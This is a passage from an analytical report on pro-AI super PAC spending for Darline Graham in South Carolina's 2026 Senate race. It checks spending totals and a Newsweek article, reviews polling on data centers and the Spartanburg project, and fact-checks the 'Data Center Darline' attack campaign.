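The table shows the money spent from her brother's primary to the weeks after the election. Each amount is a running total, so adding the rows would count the same money more than once. The September figure comes from *Data Center Darline* (2026), an attack website that Andrews's campaign paid for. The site linked to the FEC notices on which it based the figure.

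| Date of count | Committee | Candidate supported | Total so far | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | American Mission | Lindsey Graham | $305,000 | Advertising in the June primary | AdImpact |
| 19 August | Probably American Mission | Darline Graham | About $500,000 | Runoff | Raw Story |
| 28 September | American Mission | Darline Graham | Over $1.1 million | Runoff and general election | *Data Center Darline* |
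| 8 October | American Mission | Lindsey Graham | $374,286 | Primary and general election | Citation Needed |
| 8 October | American Mission | Darline Graham | $1,194,965 | Runoff and general election | Citation Needed |
| 21 October | American Mission and Fellowship PAC | Darline Graham | $2,291,378 | Runoff and general election | Citation Needed |
| 26 October | Building the Future | Darline Graham | $1.5 million reserved | Advertisements from 17 October | The New York Times |
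| 30 October | Pro-AI groups | Darline Graham | $4.5 million | All support | Rouhandeh |
| 1 December | Building the Future | Darline Graham | $2.51 million | All support | Transformer |

The two figures for Lindsey Graham differ by about $69,000, probably because AdImpact counts only advertising, while committees must also report costs such as text messages and production. The reported purposes are also broad, and if the Campaign Legal Center is right that American Mission pays through shell companies, even the full filings would not show who made the advertisements or what each one cost.

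The row for 21 October includes money from Fellowship PAC, a cryptocurrency group whose spending does not belong in a count of AI spending. On that date, Citation Needed reported a combined $924,286 from American Mission and Fellowship PAC for Lindsey Graham. Two weeks earlier, it had reported $374,286 from American Mission alone. The $550,000 difference was almost certainly Fellowship PAC's earlier support for him, since neither group had any reason to start spending on him three months after his death.

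On October 8, Citation Needed put total PAC spending on the race at $2.1 million, but its two entries for American Mission came to only $1.57 million. The same $550,000 from Fellowship PAC explains the gap. Adding it gives $2.12 million, which leaves room for no more than about $30,000 of Fellowship money for Darline Graham by that date.

Over the next 13 days, the total spent to elect her rose by $1,096,413. Citation Needed did not divide this increase between American Mission and Fellowship PAC, so American Mission's total for her on 21 October could have been anywhere from $1.19 million to $2.29 million.

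### Why the $4.5 million cannot come from Q3 reports

Rouhandeh attributed the $4.5 million to Q3 reports, which cover the period ending 30 September. American Mission's total for Graham was $1,194,965 on 8 October, and Building the Future had spent nothing by the end of September. The Q3 reports could therefore account for at most $1.2 million, a little over a quarter of that amount.

The rest came later:

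$4,500,000 − $1,194,965 = $3,305,035

If Newsweek counted American Mission's spending on her brother as hers, the later portion is smaller:

$4,500,000 − $1,194,965 − $374,286 = $2,930,749

So pro-AI groups spent between $2.9 million and $3.3 million, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the total, in about three weeks after 8 October. American Mission's spending up to 14 October would also have appeared in its pre-general report, due on 22 October. Before the election, only the 24-hour notices publicly recorded spending after 14 October.

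Newsweek must have used those notices, or a tracker that includes them, because the outside spending totals on the FEC's *GRAHAM, DARLINE* page come from regular reports and leave out the rapid notices. Most likely, Rouhandeh combined the Q3 reports with later notices and mentioned only the reports. The attribution would then be wrong, but the $4.5 million figure could still be correct.

The $4.5 million total is plausible. If Building the Future had spent $2.51 million by 30 October, American Mission would have needed to spend about $1.99 million to make up the rest, which is within the range Citation Needed's figures allow. This calculation doesn't include any money from Fellowship PAC or any of the money for Lindsey Graham.

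The total could also include her brother's $374,286. American Mission would then need to have spent only about $1.62 million for her, which is also within the range, so the arithmetic cannot show whether his money was counted. It probably was not, because the FEC gives every candidate a separate identification number and Newsweek's article was about Darline Graham by name. A count by surname and state could have merged the siblings, but that would have inflated her total by only about 9%.

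It is also possible that Newsweek treated Fellowship PAC as a pro-AI group. What American Mission and Fellowship PAC had spent by 21 October, plus Building the Future's final total, comes to $4.8 million. To get $4.5 million, Newsweek would have had to count before Building the Future finished spending.

### Building the Future

More than half of the $4.5 million probably came from Building the Future, a super PAC that did not exist when Graham entered the Senate. Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, announced the super PAC on 31 August as part of its campaign to defend data centers. The super PAC would support state and federal candidates who agreed with that agenda and oppose those who did not. At the time, the nonprofit told Axios that it was focusing on issues, not specific races.

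The group planned to support a bipartisan slate of candidates, but Transformer's tracker shows that all its independent expenditures in federal races up to 1 December went to support Darline Graham. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, according to CoStar News' *Developers, tech billionaires seek to turn tide of data center resistance* (2026). All three had also backed Leading the Future from the start.

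The New York Times reported on 26 October that the group had reserved $1.5 million of advertising, which began running on 17 October. A group can enlarge, cut or cancel a reservation, whereas the $2.51 million in Transformer's tracker is spending that the group reported to the FEC. The extra $1 million could be more airtime or other costs, such as production and digital advertising.

The group's two advertisements praised Graham's work at the state agency for blind residents. They presented her as a public servant with a record of helping people, which was a useful answer to the complaint that nobody knew who she was. Neither advertisement mentioned data centers, which the group existed to promote, or explained why people with a financial interest in AI were paying for it.

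The start date also meant that no FEC report before the election showed how much each backer had given to Building the Future. The group had raised nothing by 30 September, so its Q3 report listed no contributors. Voters could still read in the press who backed it.

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios in July that its money would help build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Build American AI said that Building the Future would help candidates who supported data centers. Neither statement was about Graham in particular, but the second describes her better. She had said in an August debate that the country needed to build data centers, at a time when many other Republicans were avoiding the subject. She had no long record on innovation or AI, and Rouhandeh noted that she had been in Congress too briefly for Newsweek to give her an AI policy score.

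American Mission may also have backed Darline Graham because it had already supported her brother, who held the seat before her. Much of the rest of his political operation moved to her too.

### The sum beside the rest of the race

The pro-AI groups spent more than twice as much to elect Graham as her campaign had raised. The FEC's undated summary of her account shows receipts of $1.92 million and spending of $1.28 million. Individuals had given $724,282 directly, and PACs and other committees had given $499,500. Most of the rest, $672,864, came from other committees she had authorized to raise money for her.

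Very little of the campaign's money came from the AI industry. By 21 October, Andreessen Horowitz, Microsoft, Palantir and one other company, or their executives, had given Graham $34,116, according to Citation Needed. Her campaign could spend that money as it liked. By the end of October, pro-AI groups had spent about 130 times as much on their own messages.

Andrews's campaign was much better funded than Graham's. It raised $10.8 million between May 2025 and the end of June 2026, before Graham entered the race, and still had $4.1 million of it left. Graham's campaign could not match that in the time available, and outside groups made up much of the difference.

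Darline Graham had other large supporters in the fall besides the pro-AI groups. Security is Strength had reserved $8.4 million of advertising, according to AdImpact. It made the first bookings at the end of June, when Lindsey Graham was still the nominee. In early October a Republican super PAC was putting $5 million into the race, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Each sum was larger than the pro-AI groups' $4.5 million, but both were planned spending, not totals from filings.

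Andrews also had outside help from a new group, Fresh Start South Carolina, which began a $2.5 million advertising campaign for her in September (Wu, 2026, *Democratic group launches campaign to boost Graham challenger*). The campaign was mainly about health care and centered on Andrews's work as a pediatrician. Building the Future reported spending almost the same amount for Graham, $2.51 million.

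Advertising in the June primary and the first month of the special primary had reached $29.3 million by 10 August, according to AdImpact, before the runoff and nearly all of the general election campaign. Even if all of the $4.5 million had gone on advertising, it would have been a modest part of what all sides spent on the seat during 2026.

The money mattered more than its share of the year's total suggests because of its timing. At least $2.9 million of it came after 8 October, when Graham was defending a seat Republicans had expected to hold easily. A New York Times/Siena poll of 28 October showed her and Andrews tied at 48%.

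## July to October 2026: opposition to data centers and the South Carolina campaign

Annie Andrews attacked Darline Graham over data centers when most Americans did not want one near their homes. The buildings cover large areas of land, use a lot of electricity and need water to cool the computers. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports an April 2026 Gallup poll that asked people why they opposed or favored having one in their area. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher utility bills or public money for the projects. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

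### The arguments over bills, jobs, taxes and China

In a December 2025 survey described in Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), 65% of voters were "very concerned" about what data centers would do to energy prices, and another 23% were somewhat concerned. The worry is plausible because a utility may have to build power stations and lines to serve a large data center, and may spread the cost over all its customers. Whether household bills rise depends largely on who pays for the new equipment.

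Some Republicans who favored data centers tried to deal with this. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to stop households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers need, according to Rouhandeh. President Trump had a Ratepayer Protection Pledge. *A Palmetto Proving Ground for Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Pellegrino, 2026) made the economic case for South Carolina, arguing that the state could not afford to give up the momentum it had spent decades building.

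Data centers employ few people once they are running, although jobs are their supporters' most common argument. The largest disputed project in South Carolina, in Spartanburg County, was to create 27 jobs for an investment of $2.8 billion, or more than $100 million per job. Construction employs many more people, but only until the building is finished.

Chris Clark, who heads the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, argued in Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) that data centers suit rural areas because their small workforces don't put pressure on housing or schools. He said that a data center under construction where he lives would generate more property tax value than all the county's residents combined. Another community in south Georgia, which had lost its biggest employer and 70% of its tax base, was trying to attract one.

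Tax breaks reduce this benefit. North Carolina exempts the electricity that data centers use from sales tax, and Georgia gives them a sales tax break on computing equipment. Clark's argument can still hold despite those breaks, because he was talking about property tax. It is weaker where a county also gives up some property tax to attract the project, as Spartanburg County did.

The White House has promoted data centers as the key to beating China in AI, according to Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate. TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* reported that Trump also made a local argument in a social media post, writing that communities would only refuse data centers if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Competition with China may be a good reason for the country to build more data centers, but it doesn't give any particular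 county a reason to accept one, because the whole country would benefit while the neighbors would live with the noise and the loss of land. People can therefore consistently support data centers in general and oppose one nearby.

### What the polls found, and how wording changed the answers

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) and UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) report later polls that asked the same sort of question as Gallup and Change Research.

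| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Views on construction nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Jones | 2–18 March | US adults | 71% oppose, 27% favor; 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans strongly oppose |
| Change Research | April | Voters | 73–76% of Democrats and 53–55% of Republicans oppose |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% oppose, including 69% of Democrats |
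| UMass Poll | Published 14 September | 1,000 Americans | 65% oppose, 11% support; Republicans oppose by 52% to 18% |

Gallup asked whether people favored or opposed, strongly or somewhat, building a data center "in your area" to support AI technology in the United States. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nearby nuclear power plant when asked the same form of question, and that opposition has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. In the South, 75% opposed a nearby data center.

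The Annenberg center had found only 49% opposed in its previous survey, which also ended in March. Because the two surveys ended in the same month, most of the gap between 49% and 71% must come from differences in the questions, answer options or samples. Comparing results within a single series gives safer evidence of a trend, and Annenberg's figure rose 12 points in four months.

A neutral option seems to reduce support more than opposition. About a quarter of UMass poll respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a local data center. Opposition was six points lower than in Gallup's poll, and support was 16 points lower. The polls were six months apart, so some of the difference may be a real change of opinion. Even so, much of the support Gallup found seems to have been mild.

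Whether a poll asked about data centers nationally or locally made a larger difference, especially among Republicans. In Change Research's April poll, 47–52% of Republican voters supported building data centers nationally, although most opposed building them locally. Only 23–24% of Democrats and 29–30% of independents supported national construction. A Republican senator who said that the country needed data centers therefore had the support of about half her party's voters, but a good deal less if they thought she meant one near their homes. UMass found that even the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed a local data center by 42% to 25%.

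Polls also differed widely on how much the issue mattered to voters. In a CNN poll released on 24 September, nearly two-thirds of registered voters said AI and data centers would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). Three-quarters of Americans felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth, and 63% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats said the federal government had not done enough to regulate it. But a week earlier, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, far behind the cost of living and jobs.

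These results are compatible, because voters can call any number of issues very important when a pollster asks about each one, but have to choose among issues when they name priorities. The CNN question probably overstates how many votes data centers could change. The 16% may understate it, because someone angry about data centers might name the cost of living as a priority while thinking of electricity bills.

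Not everyone who wanted a pause wanted a permanent ban. In October, Chalfant (2026) reported in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that support for statewide moratoriums softened when AI companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and reduce the damage to the local environment. A week later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a national poll in which most people opposed building more data centers. The findings may again differ because the first poll put conditions on the construction.

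### The $2.8 billion project in Spartanburg County

The South Carolina project that Andrews used most prominently against Graham began well before Graham entered politics. NorthMark Strategies, through its subsidiary Valara Holdings, is converting a former Kohler kitchen and bath factory near Spartanburg into a $2.8 billion computing center, according to States Newsroom's *Spartanburg data center not subject to public power plant rules* (2026). The site covers 300 acres.

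The public heard of the project in early 2025, when the county council took a first vote on a tax break for an unnamed company under the code name "Project Moc-1". David Britt, then a councilman, said the project was "not a data center" and would not use more power than the factory had. In April the council approved an agreement for the company to pay a negotiated fee instead of ordinary property tax. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Summons* (2026), from a lawsuit by opponents of the project, is the source for these details and cites local newspaper reports for them.

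Valara calls the project a "high-performance computing center", which may explain Britt's denial that it was a data center. His statement about power proved to be wrong. The state first allowed 24 gas generators of 2 megawatts each. In March 2026 the company asked to add five turbines of 17 megawatts and six of 54 megawatts:

(24 × 2) + (5 × 17) + (6 × 54) = 48 + 85 + 324 = 457 megawatts

The plant would be more than nine times as large as the one the state had first approved.

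Because Valara would generate its own electricity, it would not add to demand on the grid or directly raise residents' power bills. This avoids the most common economic objection to data centers, but it would put a gas-fired power station beside the neighbors. Hundreds of people attended a public meeting in June to object to the noise and air pollution they expected from the turbines. Valara needs environmental permits before it can begin operating, according to the S.C. Department of Environmental Services (2026), which held the hearing on its draft air permit on 25 June.

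Opponents also asked the state's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, to review the project. In Southern Environmental Law Center's *Petition for Declaratory Order* (2026), the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy and a residents' group, Concerned Citizens of Spartanburg County, argued that Valara was already building without the approval that state law required. In early August, their lawyers told the commission that the law covers any "major utility facility" that generates more than 75 megawatts, according to Charleston City Paper's *PSC weighs $3B data center fight* (2026). Valara's plant is six times that size, so the main question was whether a plant that serves only its owner counts as a utility facility.

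Britt had by then joined the commission. FITSNews' *S.C. Data Center Drama* (2026) reported that the opponents asked the commission to remove him from the case because he had publicly promoted the project and disparaged its critics. He recused himself and left the room for the vote.

On 27 August the other commissioners ruled unanimously for Valara, because the plant would not send electricity to the grid for public use. The company said it had only wanted the commission to read the law as written. Kate Mixson, a lawyer for the opponents, said companies like Valara could now "build power plants of any size without any oversight from the commission". The state's environmental regulators still have to approve the turbines, but the opponents say the commission would have taken a broader view, weighing a project's harms against the benefits its developer promises.

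In its lawsuit, filed on 6 July, the residents' group challenges Spartanburg County's decision to treat the data center as a "minor" land development, which needs only a review by county staff. A "major" development goes before the Planning Commission, where residents can comment and the commissioners must explain their decision. The group wants the court to require a major development permit and to stop the county from processing the project as a minor one.

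The county's ordinance favors the residents' reading but doesn't settle the matter. It gives signs, single-family houses and temporary uses as examples of minor developments, and industrial parks, shopping centers and "similar developments" as examples of major ones. The examples the complaint quotes don't include data centers, so the court would have to decide whether a $2.8 billion computing center is similar enough to an industrial park.

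The group also accuses Valara of splitting the project between two applications, so that the first, in July 2025, disclosed only part of it. NorthMark replied that it was obtaining permits and building in phases, and that it had shared detailed plans with county and state officials from the start, according to Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Residents sue over data center permits*. Phased construction could explain the two applications, but not why either counted as minor. Sharing plans with officials also doesn't address the residents' complaint that the public wasn't told.

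The lawsuit continued after the utility ruling. Valara said it was confident in its position and complied with all the rules that applied to it.

### Moratoriums in Republican counties

South Carolina had no statewide rules for data centers, so counties began to pause construction while they wrote their own, according to Blythewood Online's *SC counties are enacting data center moratoriums* (2026). In June, Spartanburg's council voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium on future projects, in the first of several required votes. The moratorium would not stop Valara. In late August, county zoning officials rejected an appeal from another company, LightHouse, which wanted to build a 200,000-square-foot data center near Interstate 85.

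Between January and early October, 13 of South Carolina's 46 counties passed data center moratoriums, six of them in September, and at least two more counties were considering one. *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail* (OToole, 2026) described this as a broad grassroots backlash. The moratoriums are often short. Colleton County passed a six-month one in May, according to 404 Media's *An incomplete list of successful anti-data center legislation*. Clarendon County's moratorium also lasts six months and covers large battery installations as well. Environmental campaigners welcomed it but wanted the county to close a loophole and be more open with the public, according to The Sumter Item's *State advocates welcome new data center moratorium in Clarendon* (2026).

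Colleton County, which has about 38,600 people and voted for Trump by almost 20 points, shows why the issue was dangerous for a Republican. The developer Eagle Rock Partners proposed the state's first one-gigawatt data center there, in an area of marshes and largely undeveloped land. One gigawatt is more than twice the power of Valara's planned plant. Heatmap counted 129 contested data centers in Republican-voting areas nationwide, most of them in rural counties.

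Republican politicians in the state noticed the opposition. Nancy Mace, a congresswoman who was running for governor, called in May for a one-year moratorium on new data centers across South Carolina. The state had about 44 in operation, compared with 398 in Virginia and 296 in Texas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nancy Mace calls for data center construction freeze in South Carolina* (2026). State Senator Martin's web page on the Spartanburg project, *NorthMark Data Center*, described efforts to make permitting, oversight and water use more transparent, a more modest aim than stopping construction.

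### What Andrews and Graham proposed

Andrews wanted a two-year moratorium on data center development. She said it would give communities and local officials time to negotiate with "very wealthy, powerful corporations", according to WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026). She also promised, "If a community says no, the answer is no."

Graham supported building more data centers and argued that the industry was important to America's technological competitiveness. She opposed moratoriums but supported local control. According to Rouhandeh, she said in the August debate among Republican candidates, "We need to build data centers." Andrews's website quoted her as saying "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers." The quotations may differ because she made the point more than once.

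The candidates disagreed less about local control than the campaign suggested. Both would let a community refuse a data center, but they differed over counties that wanted one. Graham would let such a county go ahead, while Andrews's moratorium would make it wait two years. Andrews's answer was that a small county has little bargaining power against a large company that wants a quick decision. The Spartanburg dispute partly supports her, since the council agreed to a tax break long before the public knew how large the power plant would be. But a moratorium would also delay projects in places like the south Georgia community that had lost most of its tax base.

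Winning the election would not have been enough for either candidate to put their position into effect. US senators do not decide county zoning or grant building permits. A national moratorium would have to pass Congress, where Andrews would have been one of 100 senators, and a state moratorium would have to pass the state legislature.

### Checking the "Data Center Darline" attack

Andrews's attack website, *Data Center Darline*, showed clips of Graham's debate answers, a count of the super PAC money spent to help her, and news about disputed projects in the state. Andrews also used the nickname often while campaigning.

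The claims about what Graham said and who had spent money for her are sound. The debate quotes fit her stated position, and the site's spending total and the donors it named match Citation Needed's records.

The most serious charge was that Graham, "as one of her first acts as a Senator", had supported a bill that gave data centers nearly $70 billion in tax breaks. This is almost certainly false as written. The campaign's supporting links lead to an article about tax breaks in 2025 and another about the "Big Beautiful Bill", the large tax and spending law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. Her brother, Lindsey Graham, voted for that law, but Darline Graham could not have, because she joined the Senate a year after it was signed.

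She may have voted in 2026 for a later bill that kept or extended the tax breaks. If so, Andrews's campaign should have named that bill, because the articles it cited could not support a claim about her voting record. The campaign also should have explained the $70 billion more fully. One of the linked articles is about benefits to factories as well as data centers, so the law's tax breaks were not for data centers alone.

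The site also claimed that the tax breaks "will increase electricity and water bills" for families in the state. That could happen if the tax breaks led to more construction and utilities passed the costs on to households. But the claim is a prediction, and the site's main local example would generate its own electricity.

The site then listed the projects in Spartanburg and Colleton counties under the heading "Darline's data centers". The projects were fair examples of what data center development could mean for South Carolina, but it was unfair to call them hers. Spartanburg County approved its tax agreement 15 months before she took office, and Colleton County passed its moratorium two months before she did.

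Government That Works PAC, an outside group that had been supporting Democratic Senate candidates, took up the nickname in an October advertisement. The ad showed portraits of past South Carolina leaders while a narrator asked whether Graham was ready to join them. The narrator said that Washington insiders had handpicked her and that "now data centers are bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations." Rouhandeh called the sponsor a dark money group.

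The "bankrolling" claim was only loosely true. The money did not go to Graham's campaign, and most of it came from investors and executives, not from data centers. The "no regulations" claim was overstated. Graham supported local control, which includes a county's power to refuse a project, and the pro-AI groups said they wanted light national rules.

"Handpicked" was a fair description of her appointment, but Republican voters then chose her as their nominee.

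The attack was based on a real statement by Graham and real spending by groups, but it added a false voting record and exaggerated the rest. The nickname also gave voters one thing to remember about Graham, who was still little known, and this effect had little to do with AI.

It is hard to tell how much this helped Andrews. The 48–48 tie in the late October New York Times/Siena poll showed that she was competitive in a strongly Republican state, but not why. In a statement to Newsweek, Andrews listed data centers alongside lower costs, ending a war and fixing health care. She was also well funded, and her opponent had been in politics for three months.

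### The Republican memo and the industry's advertising

Democrats in Ohio had tried the same approach first. Sherrod Brown, the former senator, spent millions of dollars on summer ads calling Husted "the face of data centers". Husted had courted the industry for years as lieutenant governor. The National Republican Senatorial Committee privately warned AI companies that his defeat could weaken national support for data centers, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

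The memo leaked in August. It was a request for help from a committee that works to elect Republicans, so the committee had a strong incentive to tell the companies that a Republican defeat would be bad for business. Still, the argument was reasonable, because other politicians would be less willing to welcome data centers if they believed a senator had lost his seat over them, even if he had lost for another reason.

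Some governors who had courted the industry were already changing course. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had called his state "the epicenter of AI development", now wanted to restrict data centers in rural areas and end their tax incentives. His Democratic opponent had called Texas the "wild west of data centers". In Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro, a Democrat facing a Republican challenger, imposed broad new safeguards in August. The issue threatened politicians of either party who had welcomed the projects, and in South Carolina Graham chose to welcome them after others had begun to back away.

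Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, announced its campaign for data centers on 31 August, less than two weeks after Axios reported the warning. The timing is consistent with a response to the memo, but a $50 million fund must have taken longer than that to raise. The campaign began in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas, where the industry had projects to protect. Sludge reported that OpenAI was planning a very large data center in Ohio and a $15 billion one in Port Washington, Wisconsin, while Kansas had many in development and candidates for governor in both parties were arguing about a moratorium. South Carolina was not among the first three states, and the industry helped Graham mainly by supporting her election directly.

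The nonprofit had also tried to show it had ordinary supporters. Earlier in 2026, it spent more than $500,000 to acquire a list of followers. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, had worked for a Republican digital firm and advised a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, had been campaigning since 2024 through advocacy groups it set up in eight states under the name America Connects, with local names such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. In their advertisements, the groups promised "good-paying jobs" and answered local opponents' objections. The advertisements in Virginia, Texas, Pennsylvania, Georgia and North Carolina had nearly 54 million views on YouTube.

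View counts do not measure persuasion, and one person can account for many views. Opposition to data centers in Annenberg's national surveys rose from 49% to 61% between March and July 2026, after these groups had been advertising for more than a year. It might have risen faster without their ads. But the groups had not made data centers popular by the time Graham needed votes, so Building the Future had a good reason to talk about her work with blind residents instead.

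## 30 October 2026: what Newsweek counted and what its totals show

Rouhandeh's Newsweek article opened with the nickname "Data Center Darline" for Graham and counted over $29 million in pro-AI spending nationwide, with $18.5 million spent on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Pro-AI groups had spent $4.5 million on Graham, over three times what they had spent on any other candidate. Representative Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat on whom they had spent more than $1 million.

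AI-skeptic groups had spent another $21 million. They used $11 million to support candidates and nearly $10 million to oppose others, with $9 million spent against Republicans and less than $1 million against Democrats. Their main target was Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican. Newsweek named only two candidates who had received more than $1 million in support from these groups, Representative Valerie Foushee and the Texas Republican Carlos De La Cruz. It also misnamed Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, as "Amy" and wrote that Foushee represents California instead of North Carolina.

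Newsweek counted independent expenditures from FEC filings and left out 501(c)(4) nonprofits. It did not name the groups in either camp, give a closing date for its totals or explain how it handled amended reports.

Newsweek also described the money as "direct spending on candidates", which readers could confuse with direct contributions to a campaign. Citation Needed's *Elections* counts the two separately. Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska, for example, received $231,300 in direct contributions from AI companies and executives. None of the AI super PACs that *Elections* tracks spent anything on his race, so a count like Newsweek's would show nothing for him.

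### The Bores race is missing from both totals

Comparing Newsweek's figures with Citation Needed's shows roughly which groups Newsweek counted and what it left out. The table uses Citation Needed's figures for the Leading the Future network in early December and the Public First network on 22 October.

| Way of counting | Result | Newsweek's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's support for Republicans | $18.8 million | $18.5 million |
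| Leading the Future's support for Democrats | $10.6 million | $11 million |
| The same, without Jesse Jackson Jr. | $9.2 million | $11 million |
| Leading the Future's support for and opposition to Democrats | $18.8 million | $11 million |
| Public First's support for candidates of both parties | $22.1 million | $11 million |
| The same, without Alex Bores | $8.9 million | $11 million |

Newsweek's pro-AI figures closely match what the Leading the Future network spent supporting candidates. Newsweek may also have counted Meta's committees, but those spent too little on Congress to change the figures. The $11 million for Democrats is probably $10.6 million rounded up. That would explain why Newsweek gave the total as "over $29 million" when its two party figures add up to $29.5 million.

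The match shows that Newsweek's figure excludes the $8.2 million that Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent against Bores in the June primary in Manhattan. Newsweek called its figure the total of pro-AI independent expenditures, but including that money would have brought it to more than $37 million, so the published figure was too low by more than a fifth.

It seems unlikely that Newsweek counted only money spent in support of candidates, because it counted the skeptic groups' opposition spending and it would be odd to treat the two camps differently. Counting only support also wouldn't explain why Bores is missing from the skeptic figures. By 22 October the Public First network alone had spent $22.1 million supporting candidates, including $13.2 million for Bores. That total is twice Newsweek's figure for all skeptic groups.

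Newsweek also doesn't seem to have left out everyone who had lost a primary. Think Big spent $1.4 million on Jackson, an Illinois Democrat who lost his. Without that money, the network's support for Democrats would have been no more than $9.2 million. Newsweek's $11 million is too high for that, unless it included another pro-AI group that spent heavily on Democrats.

The simplest explanation is that Newsweek left out the Bores race. The Leading the Future network's opposition spending all went against him, so leaving out his race has the same effect on the pro-AI total as leaving out all opposition spending. It also brings the skeptic total down to about the right level. Newsweek may have treated the race as a special case, or its data may have lacked it. Either way, it should have told readers that its totals excluded the race on which AI groups had spent the most.

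The Graham figures match less closely. By early December, Citation Needed put spending for her at $5.2 million, $700,000 more than Newsweek did, but its total for all Republicans was only $300,000 higher. Newsweek may have taken her figure from an earlier date than its party totals, or included about $400,000 for other Republicans from a group outside the network. The difference is too small to matter to the party split.

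### Checking the claims about individual candidates

Citation Needed lists three Democrats besides Torres who received more than $1 million in pro-AI support. Jackson received $1.4 million, while Ben McAdams of Utah and Melissa Bean of Illinois each received $1.1 million, the same as Torres. Jackson's defeat might explain why Newsweek did not mention him, but McAdams and Bean had won their primaries. McAdams was still the Democratic candidate on 2 November, when Koltai described an advertisement for him.

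Newsweek probably meant sitting members of Congress. It had scored them on AI policy a month earlier, and its sentence about Torres also gave his score. Of the four, only Torres was in office, so "the only sitting Democrat" would have been correct. The next sitting Democrat, Joseph Morelle of New York, had $985,500, just under $1 million. But Newsweek did not limit skeptic support to sitting members, since De La Cruz was not in Congress.

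The claim that Graham had received over three times as much as anyone else is correct if it refers to pro-AI support. Jackson came second, with $1.43 million by Transformer's count, and Graham's $4.5 million is 3.1 times that.

Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, could have been a closer second, because published figures for him differ. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* had American Mission's spending on him at $877,000 by 25 May. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gave $590,428. If these were separate sums, Flint's total would be:

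$877,000 + $590,428 = $1,467,428

Even if the $590,000 and $877,000 for Flint were separate sums, Graham's total would still be 3.07 times as large as the two combined. But they probably overlap, because the tracker shows American Mission's running total for Flint at $590,000 just before it rose to $877,000. Flint is also absent from Citation Needed's list of the network's eight largest totals, the smallest of which is Morelle's $985,500. He must therefore have received less than that, so Graham's total was more than four and a half times his.

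The Public First network spent at least $13.2 million to elect Bores, almost three times the $4.5 million spent for Graham, so Graham was not the largest beneficiary when pro-AI and AI-skeptic spending are counted together. Newsweek was also wrong to say that only Foushee and De La Cruz had more than $1 million in skeptic support.

### The skeptic groups and Jon Husted

Most of the $9 million that Newsweek counted as attacks on Republicans came from groups outside the Public First network. By 22 October, that network had spent $838,300 opposing Republicans, according to Citation Needed. Most of it, $740,300, was spent against Daniel Franzese in Florida's 25th District, where the network supported another Republican, Scott Singer. The other $98,000 was spent against a candidate in a Texas Republican runoff. None of this money helped a Democrat, although all of it would be included in a total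 for "attacking Republicans".

The attacks on Husted were different, because he was running in a general election against a Democrat, Sherrod Brown. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic PAC that favors AI regulation, was spending $2.5 million on advertisements against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*. Public First also entered the general election in late October and had spent $1.1 million by the morning of 26 October. Even if it had spent all of that against Republicans, the known total would be:

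$838,300 + $2,500,000 + $1,100,000 = $4,438,300

That is about half of Newsweek's $9 million. The rest must have come from other groups or from heavy spending in the last days of October.

Cama (2026), in *Greens take on Husted in $9M Ohio Senate race ad campaign*, reported in August that three environmental groups ran a campaign against Husted that also cost $9 million. It criticized him over a scandal involving an Ohio utility company, so it doesn't belong in a count of AI spending. Newsweek almost certainly did not include all of it, because that would have left nothing in its $9 million total for the groups that did campaign on AI.

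The smaller sum that skeptics spent against Democrats may have come from Abundant Future, a super PAC with Silicon Valley backers. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* shows that Abundant Future spent $621,000 against Saikat Chakrabarti, a Democrat running for Congress in California, and received $500,000 from Public First Action. Alternatively, Newsweek may have counted some of the $1 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported against Jackson in March and later withdrew. Citation Needed lists no spending by the Public First network against Democrats.

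Newsweek did not say how much the skeptics had spent against Husted, but it cannot have been more than $9 million, their total for all Republicans. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Husted was the skeptics' largest target, but their spending was a small part of the outside money in his race.

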